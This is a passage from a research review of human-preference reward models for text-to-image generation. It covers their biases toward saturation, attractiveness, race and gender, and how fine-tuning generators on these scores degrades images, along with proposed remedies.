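The researchers also scored about 10,000 real paintings, both abstract and representational, with captions written by a vision-language model. The paintings' average HPSv3 score was 5.86, which would rank tenth of 12 on HPSv3's August 2025 leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while attractive generated images often score between 10 and 15. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so the paintings' content was recognizable.

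However, the leaderboard used different prompts, and preference training doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. The paintings' low rank is therefore weaker evidence than the earlier tests, which compared two images for the same prompt.

### Colour, guidance and blur

The clearest test of a single visual property is in *Guidance Matters* (2026), which varied only the colour saturation of 20 photographs from MS-COCO. HPS v2 and ImageReward scores each rose significantly with saturation for 14 of the photographs. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20. Nobody rated the edited photographs, so the test doesn't show at what point the scores begin to reward more saturation than people like.

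Saturation also complicates comparisons between generation methods, because strong guidance tends to produce vivid colours. At each step, the generator predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt (ε_cond) and once without it (ε_uncond), then combines the predictions:

ε = ε_uncond + ω(ε_cond − ε_uncond)

A guidance scale above 1 exaggerates the prompt's effect. For "An astronaut riding a horse", the HPS v2 score rose from 31.45 at a scale of 5.5 to 32.60 at a scale of 20, although the researchers considered the image quality worse. ImageReward's average also rose over this range. PickScore and the LAION predictor were less affected, though the researchers still list PickScore among the biased scorers in their discussion.

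To show how misleading this can be, the researchers designed a new guidance method that they didn't expect to improve the images. HPS v2 scored its images higher than those made with standard guidance in 67% of comparisons. But the new method had an effective guidance scale of about 8.3, while the standard scale was 5.5. When the researchers raised standard guidance to match, the new method won only 47% of comparisons. Reporting only the first result could make a change in guidance strength look like a better method.

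Users' choices may be one source of this preference. Kirstain and colleagues found that Pick-a-Pic users usually preferred images made with a guidance scale of 9 to those made with a scale of 3. They might not prefer a scale of 20, but a reward model can extend the trend beyond what people's preferences support.

Different reward models favour different colours. *Follow-Your-Preference* trained generators on pairs labelled by each reward model and inspected the results. HPS v2 led to bright, detailed and vivid pictures, and PickScore to dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) associates HPS v2 with reddish tones, PickScore with purple and ImageReward with overexposure. These observations are less reliable than the saturation test, because fine-tuning changes many things at once.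 Liu and colleagues also found that PickScore favours detailed pictures, which conflicts with the *Follow-Your-Preference* result.

Most reward models did well on the artifact test by Chen and colleagues, which included 350 images made to look out of focus and 350 with motion blur. The prompts in that test didn't ask for blur, so it was correct to score the blurred images lower. HPSv3 was wrong to score blurred AVA photographs lower when the prompt asked for blur.

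There is less evidence about phrases such as "highly detailed", which many users add to prompts. Kirstain and colleagues' best-of-100 experiment used such phrases, including "breathtaking" and "award-winning", but didn't separate their effect from the effect of the starting noise. None of these studies tested contrast or central composition on its own.

The words in the prompt given to the reward model can change its score. Shen and colleagues scored the same image twice with HPS v2.1, once with "Realistic photo" added to the prompt and once with "CG Render". The difference between the scores indicates how much better the image fits the first description. Because the image's vector is the same both times, any preference that doesn't depend on the added words cancels out.

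### Should a score reflect majority taste?

Guo and colleagues accept that these reward models find images that people generally like, as their developers intended. Most users want attractive pictures, and when someone asks only for "a panda", majority taste is a reasonable guide to the lighting and sharpness they would like.

Most people's preference for sharp pictures is a poor guide when the prompt asks for something else. Suppose a user asks for a blurred, underexposed snapshot of a panda, and the software generates 16 images and keeps the one with the highest HPSv3 score. That image may well be the sharpest and brightest of the 16.

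HPSv3 could still be predicting its annotators' choices correctly. In the main test, Guo and colleagues established which image fitted the prompt better, not which one people preferred. Some raters may prefer the clean image even after reading the prompt. *DeDPO* (2026) reports that people often overlook a missing detail or a requested style such as "painting" if the image looks realistic. A reward model trained on such choices would learn this bias, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

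Guo and colleagues point to Google's Nano Banana as evidence that a model can support unusual requests without making ordinary images worse. When the prompt asked for an unattractive image, the HPSv3 score of its output fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.1 points for DanceFlux.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of majority taste without letting it override the prompt. They randomly varied brightness, contrast and saturation while training their reward model, so that it would depend less on these properties. Generators still drifted towards photorealism during fine-tuning, even when the prompt asked for a cartoon.

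They therefore added a veto. A vision-language model compares the new image with one that the original generator made for the same prompt. If the new image is more photorealistic and the prompt asks for a cartoon, a positive preference reward becomes zero, while a negative reward stays the same. Avoiding photorealism earns no extra reward, so the generator can't raise its score by making every image look like a cartoon. However, developers can only write a check for a kind of drift they have noticed, so an unnoticed bias would still affect training.

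## Do the scores favour some faces and groups of people?

Most human-preference reward models tested so far give more attractive faces higher scores, even if the prompt asks only for "a photo of a face". Their scores also vary with the apparent race and gender of the person in the image, though studies differ on which groups score higher. These differences could come from the people who judged the training images, from the images themselves, or from CLIP's original training.

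### Attractive faces in human rankings

For *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, 47 people ranked sets of four faces. The researchers told them that all the images were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the images by fidelity or quality, and others by aesthetic preference. They then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

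The main test compared only the two photographs in each set, because neither contained generation errors. Under both instructions, participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetics). The tendency was stronger with the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), so asking about fidelity instead seems to reduce the effect without removing it.

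The order of the tasks weakens this evidence. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so someone who had just ranked a face first may have rated it higher to be consistent. Collecting the attractiveness ratings from a separate group would avoid this.

The researchers also used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. When the less attractive photograph in each set (average attractiveness rating 34.1) competed with the more attractive AI image (67.9), the AI images finished about 124 Elo points ahead, which means winning about 67% of comparisons. When more attractive photographs (63.5) competed with less attractive AI images (53.7), the photographs led by only 12 points. A straight line through the two results puts the AI images about 19 points ahead when the faces are equally attractive, so being real gave the photographs no visible advantage.

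This simulation selected images by the participants' own ratings, so it has the same problem with the order of the tasks. Leaderboards like Arena also include many images without faces. The researchers present the result as a possible weakness of such rankings, not as a measurement of how distorted they are.

### Attractiveness in the scores

To test reward models, the researchers used an editing model to strengthen or weaken one of 40 facial attributes at a time in 100 CelebA-HQ photographs. The reward models then scored the 16,000 resulting images with the prompt "a photo of a face". The table shows the two attributes whose edit strength correlated most with each model's score.

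| Scorer | Strongest correlation | Second strongest |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | Attractive (0.68) | Chubby (−0.58) |
| PickScore | Attractive (0.64) | Young (0.56) |
| HPSv3 | Attractive (0.52) | Oval face (0.47) |
| MPS | Attractive (0.49) | Pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | Wearing necklace (−0.34) |
| LAION predictor | Blond hair (0.37) | Pointy nose (0.35) |
| CLIP | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | Bushy eyebrows (0.33) |

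Attractiveness had the fourth-highest correlation with ImageReward's scores, at 0.30. It wasn't among the top five for CLIP or the LAION predictor, which suggests that the other models learned the preference from people's choices between images. Giving each image its own detailed caption weakened the correlation with attractiveness, but only ImageReward's disappeared.

ImageReward's annotation guidelines emphasise fidelity, which may explain this, since attractiveness also had a smaller effect under the fidelity instruction in the user study. But ImageReward was also initialised from BLIP and trained on different images, so the guidelines may not be the reason.

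An edit that makes a face more attractive may also change its apparent age, its makeup or the quality of the image. The researchers therefore scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five preference models trained partly on real photographs. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness labels in each of two datasets, which means that attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. Some of this correlation could still come from the photography, if more attractive people tend to appear in better-lit pictures.

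### When the prompt asks for an unattractive face

A reward model can also change the face that a generator draws. The method ReNO does this by adjusting the starting noise while leaving the generator itself unchanged. Abdel Magid and colleagues, who also used it, write each step as

ε_new = ε + η ∇[K(ε) + λ R(G(ε, p), p)]

where ε is the noise, p the prompt, G(ε, p) the resulting image and R its score. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change the noise, and η sets the size of the step. K is a regularization term on the noise, and λ determines how strongly the score counts.

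In the attractive-faces study, the researchers ran 20 optimization steps with HPS v2.1 on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". A separate network predicted attractiveness from 0 to 1. For the generator PixArt-α, the average prediction rose from 0.15 to 0.87, so the optimized images contradicted the prompt. For SDXL-Turbo, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPS v2.1's scores increased for both generators.

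In a smaller test with 300 images and three prompts about faces, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, according to an automatic classifier. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. Fine-tuning generators on HPS v2.1 or PickScore also made the faces they produced more attractive, younger and more often female.

The attractiveness figures depend on a predictor trained on ratings of real photographs, and such predictors match human ratings only moderately. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) found correlations with human ratings of 0.48 to 0.61 for three automatic measures, two of them based on the same datasets as this predictor. The measures gave faces from three recent generators no higher scores than faces in real photographs, while people rated the generated faces clearly higher.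 A rise from 0.15 to 0.87 is too large to dismiss for this reason, but smaller differences are less reliable.

### Correcting scores for attractiveness

The attractive-faces study also proposes a correction that can be applied to existing reward models:

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

Here S is the original score, Ŝ is the corrected score and A is the predicted attractiveness. If β₀ is −2, a face with an attractiveness of 0.9 loses 1.8 points and one with 0.4 loses 0.8, so the less attractive face gains one point relative to the other. The constant β₁ is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

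To find β₀ and β₁, the researchers minimized

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. I(A; Ŝ) is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score. It is zero when knowing one reveals nothing about the other.

The researchers fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on another 9,000 from each. Across four reward models, the correlations between score and attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and fell to between −0.01 and 0.11 after it. The uncorrected correlations were much lower than those in the editing experiment, probably because ordinary generated images differ in many ways besides attractiveness.

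The correction takes little compute, but the same predictor measured attractiveness for both fitting and testing, so any attractiveness it fails to detect still affects the scores. The correction could also remove useful information. If a generator's attractive faces also have fewer defects, lowering their scores penalizes some of the better images. The test didn't check whether corrected scores predict people's judgments of image quality more accurately. The correction would also be wrong for a prompt that asks for an attractive face.

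### Matched images of different people

To test whether scores differ by race or gender, researchers compare otherwise similar images of different people. Chen and colleagues did this in 2024 for 80 occupations and 60 fields of study, editing images to vary the person's age, race, gender and other characteristics. An unbiased scorer should give all versions of an image nearly the same score.

Two of their three measures divide the spread of the scores by their average, which makes results hard to compare between reward models. For example, scores of 20 and 21 have a spread of about 2% of their average. Subtracting 19 from both leaves the predicted preference unchanged but raises the spread to 33%. The third measure counts pairs whose scores differ by less than a threshold, so it also depends on the scale of the scores.

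Abdel Magid and colleagues avoided this problem by using rescaled scores. They had three sets of matched images, one of plain faces and two of people at work or in everyday settings. For each prompt, they fitted

score ≈ β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender)

The last term captures differences that apply only to a combination, such as Black women. HPS v2 and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". These models therefore don't simply associate White people with good qualities. The result fits Liu and colleagues' finding that part of a preference score doesn't depend on the prompt. By contrast, VQAScore, which is based on a model's answer to whether the image shows the text, ranked images of White people highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones.

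Gender mattered most when the prompt named an occupation. The models tended to give higher scores to images of whichever gender holds most of those jobs in the United States. They also scored men higher in some occupations where most workers are women, but didn't score women higher in any where most workers are men. The differences were smaller in images with uniforms or workplaces. When an image shows only a face, a model has little besides the person's appearance to compare with the word "nurse".

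These comparisons show that scores differ between groups, but not exactly which visual feature causes the difference. The matched images also vary in details such as earrings, facial hair and background, any of which could affect the score.

### What optimization does to the people shown

Abdel Magid and colleagues also used ReNO to optimize for these scores over 100 steps. One group of prompts asked for a full-body photo of a man or woman, often doing an everyday activity such as riding a bike. An automatic classifier checked the images for sexual content. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

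None of the prompts asked for sexual content. PickScore's training data is one possible source of the effect, because Pick-a-Pic contains sexualized images of women. Nobody has yet retrained PickScore without those images to see whether the effect disappears.

To study race, the researchers needed images of different people made from the same neutral prompt. They first searched for starting noise that made the generator draw, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt asked only for a doctor. They then optimized that noise for a higher score and classified the person's apparent race before and after:

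| Score optimized | Images of non-White people that became White |
|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

When the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it, the images of non-White people mostly kept their apparent race, so the direction of the change in score matters. If the shift towards White faces came only from the generators' tendency to draw mostly White people, any change to the carefully chosen noise would cause it. That tendency may still add to the effect.

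The classification compares each image's CLIP vector with those of photos of real people who had stated their race and gender, so CLIP's errors could affect the percentages. The researchers considered measuring skin tone instead, but found that it depended too much on the lighting of the generated image. Skin tone also leaves out other features, such as hair texture.

The direction of gender changes varied with the model and prompt. ImageReward changed more than 39% of women into men in this experiment on occupations. HPS v2.1 mostly changed men into women in the attractive-faces study, which used portraits.

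### Changing only skin lightness

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, used a more controlled test, changing only the lightness of the skin in each image, so any difference in score must come from the edit. Xu made three lighter and three darker versions of each of 210 real photographs and 54 generated images, and scored them all with the prompt "a photo".

Xu also measured how selecting the highest-scoring of four candidates would shift skin tone, compared with choosing at random. Skin tone is given as an angle:

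ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* is lightness and b* is the balance between yellow and blue. A higher angle means lighter skin, so negative shifts in the table mean a change towards darker skin.

| Scorer | Shift with generated faces | Shift with real faces |
|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | −26.1° | +0.2° (not significant) |
| HPS v2 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| PickScore | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| ImageReward | −0.2° (not significant) | −1.3° (not significant) |

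The LAION predictor shows no preference for lighter or darker skin on real faces, but on generated faces it appears to favour darker skin strongly, by about one level on a six-level scale of skin types. HPS v2's preference reverses between generated and real faces, and PickScore's is smaller on real faces. Xu attributes the large effects on generated faces mainly to differences in how the generator renders skin of different tones.

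The LAION predictor and PickScore scored real photographs highest when the skin tone was close to the original, and lower when it was made lighter or darker. Making the same change to everything except the skin lowered the scores by a similar amount, so these two models seem to penalize the alteration itself, whichever part of the image it affects.

This explanation doesn't hold for every model or every alteration. PickScore's scores rose when Xu blurred the photographs strongly, and ImageReward's rose when the colours shifted. HPS v2's scores didn't fall for any of the alterations tested. HPS v2's unscaled scores are typically around 0.3, so the sizes of its score changes aren't directly comparable with the LAION predictor's. Xu nevertheless calls HPS v2's response to skin lightness negligible because its changes are about 90 times smaller. HPS v2 also had the largest shift of the four models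 on real faces, so its preference for lighter skin deserves more attention than Xu gives it.

Xu also compared seven population groups. Only HPS v2's scores still differed significantly between groups after correction for multiple tests, but with 30 photographs per group, the test could easily have missed small differences. A similar experiment with body width was inconclusive because stretching a body distorts the image, and the scores varied with the distortion.

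Xu states that these results neither confirm nor refute the group differences that Abdel Magid and colleagues found. Making someone's skin slightly lighter doesn't change their apparent race, which also depends on hair, facial features and other cues. A reward model could respond weakly to skin lightness and still score images of Black and White people differently.

The results give a reason to repeat the group comparisons with real photographs. All three matched sets that Abdel Magid and colleagues used are synthetic, and a generator may change the lighting or rendering along with the person's race. Real photographs would avoid that problem, but they can't show the same person as a member of another race, so other differences between pictures would be harder to control.

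### Raters, training images or CLIP?

CLIP already responds to people's age, gender and race before any training on preferences. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen and Knott (2024) compared CLIP's vectors for synthetic faces with words for social traits. All three characteristics affected how closely the faces matched the words, and Black women's faces had especially extreme values. Lighting had about as much effect as age, which supports Xu's concern about rendering.

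Comparing reward models with CLIP on the same images can show what preference training adds. Cai, Qiu and colleagues made this comparison in *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), as part of a study of video generators. They used the image generator FLUX to make pictures of men and women from seven ethnic groups doing 42 everyday activities, then scored each picture against a prompt that said only "person". The table gives the average score for men minus the average for women, in standard deviations.

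| Scorer | Men minus women | Change from CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | |
| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | +0.68 (p < 0.001) |
| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | −0.03 (p = 0.62) |
| PickScore | −0.12 | −0.04 (p = 0.41) |

HPS v2.0 clearly favoured images of men, and preference training seems to be the reason. Cai and colleagues describe HPS v2.1 and PickScore as favouring women, but on average neither differed significantly from CLIP. The paper cites OpenAI's CLIP as the starting point, whereas PickScore and HPS v2 started from CLIP-H. If the comparison used OpenAI's version, the changes in the table don't come from preference training alone.

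HPS v2.0's preference may come from the raters, but the evidence is limited. Cai and colleagues looked at pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. In HPD v2, people more often chose the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they more often chose the woman for 11 of 18. If each activity were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time.

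A further experiment shows that labels can create such a preference. Cai and colleagues trained two reward models, both starting from CLIP, on the same 2.94 million pairs of images of a man and a woman, along with some ordinary pairs from HPD v2. They labelled the man as preferred in every man-woman pair for the first model, and the woman for the second. The first model scored men 1.53 higher than women, and the second scored them 0.74 lower. Since the images were identical, the labels must have caused the difference. Real raters are much less consistent, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the bias in existing models comes from raters.

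Cai and colleagues report that White people appear in 43% of the preferred images they analysed from HPD v2 and 40% of those from Pick-a-Pic, and interpret this as a preference for White people. But the generators may have produced more images of White people, which could lead to these shares even if raters treated every group equally. Checking this would require comparing how often images of each group were preferred with how often they appeared.

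Studies conflict on which ethnic group HPS scores highest. Cai and colleagues converted each model's scores into shares for seven ethnic groups, so equal treatment would give each group 14.3%. With HPS v2.0, White people had the lowest share (10.1%) and Middle Eastern people the highest (17.4%), a difference of roughly half a standard deviation in score. Abdel Magid and colleagues, who used matched images, found that HPS ranked White people highest. They don't say which version they used, and this can matter because v2.0 and v2.1 gave very different results for gender. Cai and colleagues also generated each picture separately, so clothing and backgrounds could vary with ethnicity. The evidence so far doesn't support a general claim about which ethnic group HPS v2 favours.

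Attractiveness could explain some of the differences by race. Alvero and colleagues found that, in faces from 27 generators, White faces scored 0.61 and 0.74 standard deviations higher than Black faces on two automatic measures of attractiveness. In photographs of real people, the gaps were only 0.23 and 0.38. A reward model that favours attractive faces could therefore score generated images of White people higher without responding to race directly. Measuring the attractiveness of the faces in the matched sets would show how much of the difference in scores it explains.

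## Does a higher score still mean a better image after optimization?

A higher score usually means a better image when the score is used to pick the best of a few images. The connection weakens as optimization gets stronger, and fine-tuning a generator can raise its score while making its images worse in people's judgment. Optimization is a harder test of a reward model than pairwise accuracy because it favours images the model overrates.

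### Picking the best of several images

In their best-of-100 experiment, Kirstain and colleagues also compared PickScore's selections with those of other scorers. Raters preferred PickScore's choice to CLIP-H's in 71.3% of comparisons and to the LAION predictor's in 85.1%. They preferred PickScore's choice to a random image made from the plain prompt only 71.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 85.1% and 71.4% figures imply that people would prefer the random image to the LAION predictor's choice about 70% of the time. Choosing from 100 images by looks alone therefore seems to have made the result worse. The stock phrases in some of the prompts may have contributed, because the random image was made without them.

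Xu and colleagues tested how well each model could pick the best of eight images, using 371 prompts. ImageReward's first choice was a top-ranked image 39.6% of the time, compared with 30.7% for the LAION predictor and 27.2% for CLIP. Two images could tie for the top rank. If they always did, a random pick would succeed 25% of the time, so CLIP may have been barely better than guessing. ImageReward was better at finding bad images than good ones, and gave its lowest score to a bottom-ranked image 49.1% of the time. Much of the benefit of choosing from a small set may therefore come from avoiding bad images.

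### Why selection works at first and then fails

Suppose the scores and true quality of a generator's images are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. An image with score s then has an expected quality of ρs. The highest-scoring of 16 images has an average score of 1.77, so if ρ is 0.5, its quality is on average 0.88 standard deviations above the mean, half as large a gain as in the score.

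The same assumptions connect correlation to pairwise accuracy:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A correlation of 0.5 gives 66.7%, which is typical of reward models on their own test sets.

In this model, quality never stops rising with the score. Real reward models also make large errors on rare images, though. Suppose one image in 1,000 has lurid colours that the reward model scores at 6, although its quality is −1. This lowers the overall correlation only from 0.50 to about 0.49, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect the problem. Its effect on selection grows with the number of images:

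| Images to choose from | Average score of the chosen image | Its average quality | Its average quality without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 1.04 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | −0.04 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | −1.00 | 1.93 |

If the generator makes a certain kind of lurid image once in 1,000 attempts, one will rarely appear among 16 images but almost always among 10,000, and it will get the highest score whenever it appears. Fine-tuning can go further than selection because each round of training makes high-scoring images more common, so this kind of image can become the generator's normal output.

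### When fine-tuning makes images worse

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore with Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO to groups of images instead of written answers. The average PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means people should prefer the new image about 75% of the time. But when 12 expert evaluators compared images for 100 prompts, they rated the fine-tuned generator below the original on image quality, which included freedom from distortions.

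Other reward models don't necessarily detect the damage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2. The HPS v2 score kept rising, but after about 160 training steps the images became severely oversaturated. The generator's score for following prompts, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro on 600 prompts, fell from 61.3 to 58.8. Yet PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION predictor all gave the fine-tuned generator higher average scores than the original.

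Some visible signs of reward hacking depend on the reward. Training on UnifiedReward made the images unnaturally dark, although prompt faithfulness improved. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, training the generator Janus-Pro on HPS v2 produced oversaturated backgrounds. Every reward the researchers tried led to distorted objects, such as duplicated limbs, misshapen tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

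The researchers then tested whether reward models could detect such faults, using 202 pairs in which people had labelled one image as having artifacts and the other as having none. HPS v2 scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs and the LAION predictor in 42%. ImageReward did best among the existing models, at 68%. In the earlier test by Chen and colleagues, which used deliberately damaged images, HPS v2.1 and the LAION predictor were both above 90%. Faults that generators produce themselves seem to be much harder for reward models to detect, and optimizing a generator for a score does little to prevent faults that don't lower it.

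Optimization can also reduce variety. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite studies in which different starting noise eventually led to the same high-scoring image. Standard rewards score each image separately, so they don't penalize the generator for repeating a successful image. Best-of-n selection then becomes less useful because the candidates differ little. Optimizing the starting noise can change an image's content too, including the apparent race of the people in it, as described in the previous section.

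### HPSv3++ and stronger generators

The HPSv3++ paper argues that reward models fail in these cases partly because their training pairs come from older generators, so they may misjudge images from both stronger and fine-tuned generators. The Janus-Pro experiments offer some support for this. Training on HPS v2 raised GPT-4o's realism rating for the small version of the generator from 0.36 to 0.45, but lowered it for the larger and better version from 0.55 to 0.47.

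HPDv3++ is the dataset of Qwen-Image pairs that the developers used to update HPSv3. After filtering, it has about 212,000 pairs, 117,000 for aesthetics and 95,000 for prompt faithfulness. For each of these two criteria, annotators picked the best and worst of a prompt's six images. The aesthetic guidelines list faults that older datasets rarely cover, such as repeated background patterns, over-smoothed skin and meaningless, noisy detail.

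HPSv3 agreed with people on about 74% of the aesthetic test pairs and 73% of the faithfulness pairs, but only after the filter had removed about a third of the original pairs, all of them pairs on which HPSv3 disagreed with the human label. Counting those pairs as errors lowers its agreement to roughly 53% and 48%. If most of the removed human labels were correct, HPSv3 could hardly tell Qwen-Image's best images from its worst. The higher figures are more accurate if most of those labels were mistakes.

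Training had two stages. The first used the new pairs while trying to preserve what HPSv3 had already learned. At each step, the software computed one gradient from new pairs (g_new) and one from old pairs (g_ref). If the two conflicted, it removed the conflicting part:

g = g_new − (g_new · g_ref / |g_ref|²) g_ref

For example, if g_ref is (1, 0) and g_new is (−1, 2), the update uses (0, 2), which no longer works against the old pairs.

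In the second stage, the developers added unlabelled images from generators of different strengths and from several points during fine-tuning. They trained the model to spread out its scores for images from the same prompt, and gave it the current training step as an extra input. They report that during one fine-tuning run, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores for a prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82, while HPSv3++'s rose from 1.23 to 2.67.

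This is weak evidence of better judgment, because the developers trained HPSv3++ to do that. When they kept the images the same and changed only the step number, the spread still increased in 98.3% of groups. GRPO also usually divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so multiplying them all by the same factor has no effect.

The fine-tuning results are more informative. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image shows the requested objects, with the right numbers, colours and positions. The table shows how GenEval scores changed over 500 training steps:

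| Generator | Reward model | Start | Best (step) | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | HPSv3 | 0.869 | 0.871 (100) | 0.803 |
| SDXL | HPSv3++ | 0.869 | 0.873 (100) | 0.831 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | 0.870 | 0.893 (200) | 0.825 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3++ | 0.870 | 0.908 (400) | 0.903 |
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3 | 0.947 | 0.970 (500) | 0.970 |
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3++ | 0.947 | 0.976 (300) | 0.968 |

HPSv3++ clearly delayed the decline on FLUX.1-dev and reduced it on SDXL, but SDXL still ended up worse than it started. CLIP similarity between image and prompt also fell further with HPSv3++ than with HPSv3. On FLUX.1-dev, it fell from 0.271 to 0.246 with HPSv3++ and to 0.263 with HPSv3. On Qwen-Image, it fell from 0.281 to 0.261 and 0.276, respectively. CLIP's own weaknesses could explain some of this, but these results don't show that HPSv3++ solves the problem.

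Twelve annotators compared versions of Qwen-Image fine-tuned on each reward model, using 100 prompts, and chose the version trained on the new model, HPSv3++, 77.5% of the time. The comparison didn't include the original Qwen-Image, so it doesn't show whether either version was an improvement. The developers also used aggressive training settings for Qwen-Image, which they acknowledge make both reward models easier to exploit. With gentler settings, the visible differences were smaller. Annotators may therefore have preferred the HPSv3++ version mainly because its training did less damage.

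### Which remedies held up with people?

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that this doesn't fix the causes of the problem. It is also hard to know when to stop, because the score keeps rising. In the table above, the best stopping point varied from step 100 to step 500.

Combining several reward models helps most when they measure different things. Adding CLIP to HPS v2 raised FLUX.1-dev's prompt-following score from 58.8 to 61.8, slightly above the original model's score, but Wang and colleagues still saw some oversaturation. In an experiment by Ban, Xie and colleagues, people's votes suggested that training on four similar preference models together made the images worse.

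These models often miss artifacts, so the Janus-Pro researchers added a separate check that asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. Software refined the question's wording using about 200 labelled images. The check was right on 80% of the artifact pairs, though that figure is too high if the 200 images came from those pairs. Adding the check to HPS v2 raised the larger Janus-Pro's realism rating from 0.47 to 0.66 and lowered its aesthetic rating from 0.65 to 0.58. GPT-4o gave these ratings, so they don't show that people would prefer the results.

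**Uncertainty penalties.** A developer can also lower the reward when a score seems unreliable. Suppose three reward models give one image rescaled scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.3, and another 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2. The first image has the higher average, 1.4 against 1.1. Subtracting the standard deviation of each image's scores from its average puts the second ahead, 1.02 to 0.62. *GARDO* (2025) instead uses uncertainty estimates to adjust how strongly training limits changes to the generator, and adds a reward for variety. The paper lists its need for auxiliary reward models to estimate uncertainty as a limitation. If all of these models overrate saturated images, their scores will agree and the uncertainty estimate will be too low.

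**Pairwise rewards.** Wang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the way GRPO rescales scores. Four images with scores of 3.10, 3.11, 3.12 and 3.13 get the same adjusted values as images with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so training can strongly reinforce differences that are only scoring errors. Their method, Pref-GRPO, uses UnifiedReward-Think to compare every pair of images in a group, and each image's win rate becomes its reward.

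This explanation is incomplete, because GRPO also rescales the win rates. If eight images have a clear order, the best gets an adjusted value of 1.53, however similar the images are. Win rates do limit the influence of one extreme score. If seven images score 0 and one scores 1, ordinary GRPO gives the high-scoring image an adjusted value of 2.65.

Pref-GRPO raised the prompt-following score to 69.5, compared with 63.6 for training on UnifiedReward's scores. Training on win rates computed from those scores gave only 64.3, so most of the improvement came from the new judge. Converting the scores to win rates did visibly reduce the drift towards dark images. AI models measured these improvements, and the study's human check covered only Gemini's answers about prompts, which matched the majority of annotators 83% of the time.

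Mao and colleagues update the reward model, PickScore, while training the generator, Stable Diffusion 3. Whenever the generator's images score higher on average than a set of reference images, their method retrains PickScore to score the references higher. The researchers use no human labels and assume that the references, which Qwen-Image generated, are better than whatever Stable Diffusion 3 produces.

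Evaluators preferred the new generator's image quality to that of a generator with ordinary PickScore training in 70% of comparisons, even though the two had almost the same average PickScore (22.78 and 22.82). The new generator still had lower image quality than the original Stable Diffusion 3, but evaluators preferred its aesthetics 72.6% of the time.

Replacing PickScore with DINO, a network that learns visual features without text, worked better. Evaluators rated this version above the original on aesthetics (a 72.4% win rate), prompt faithfulness and image quality. Its average PickScore barely reflected the improvement, rising only from 21.70 to 21.90, while the score had risen much more for a version whose quality evaluators found worse.

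In the Arena experiment by Ban, Hsu and colleagues, both fine-tuned generators ranked above their originals in new votes. This is the strongest human evidence for combining recent labels with other checks.
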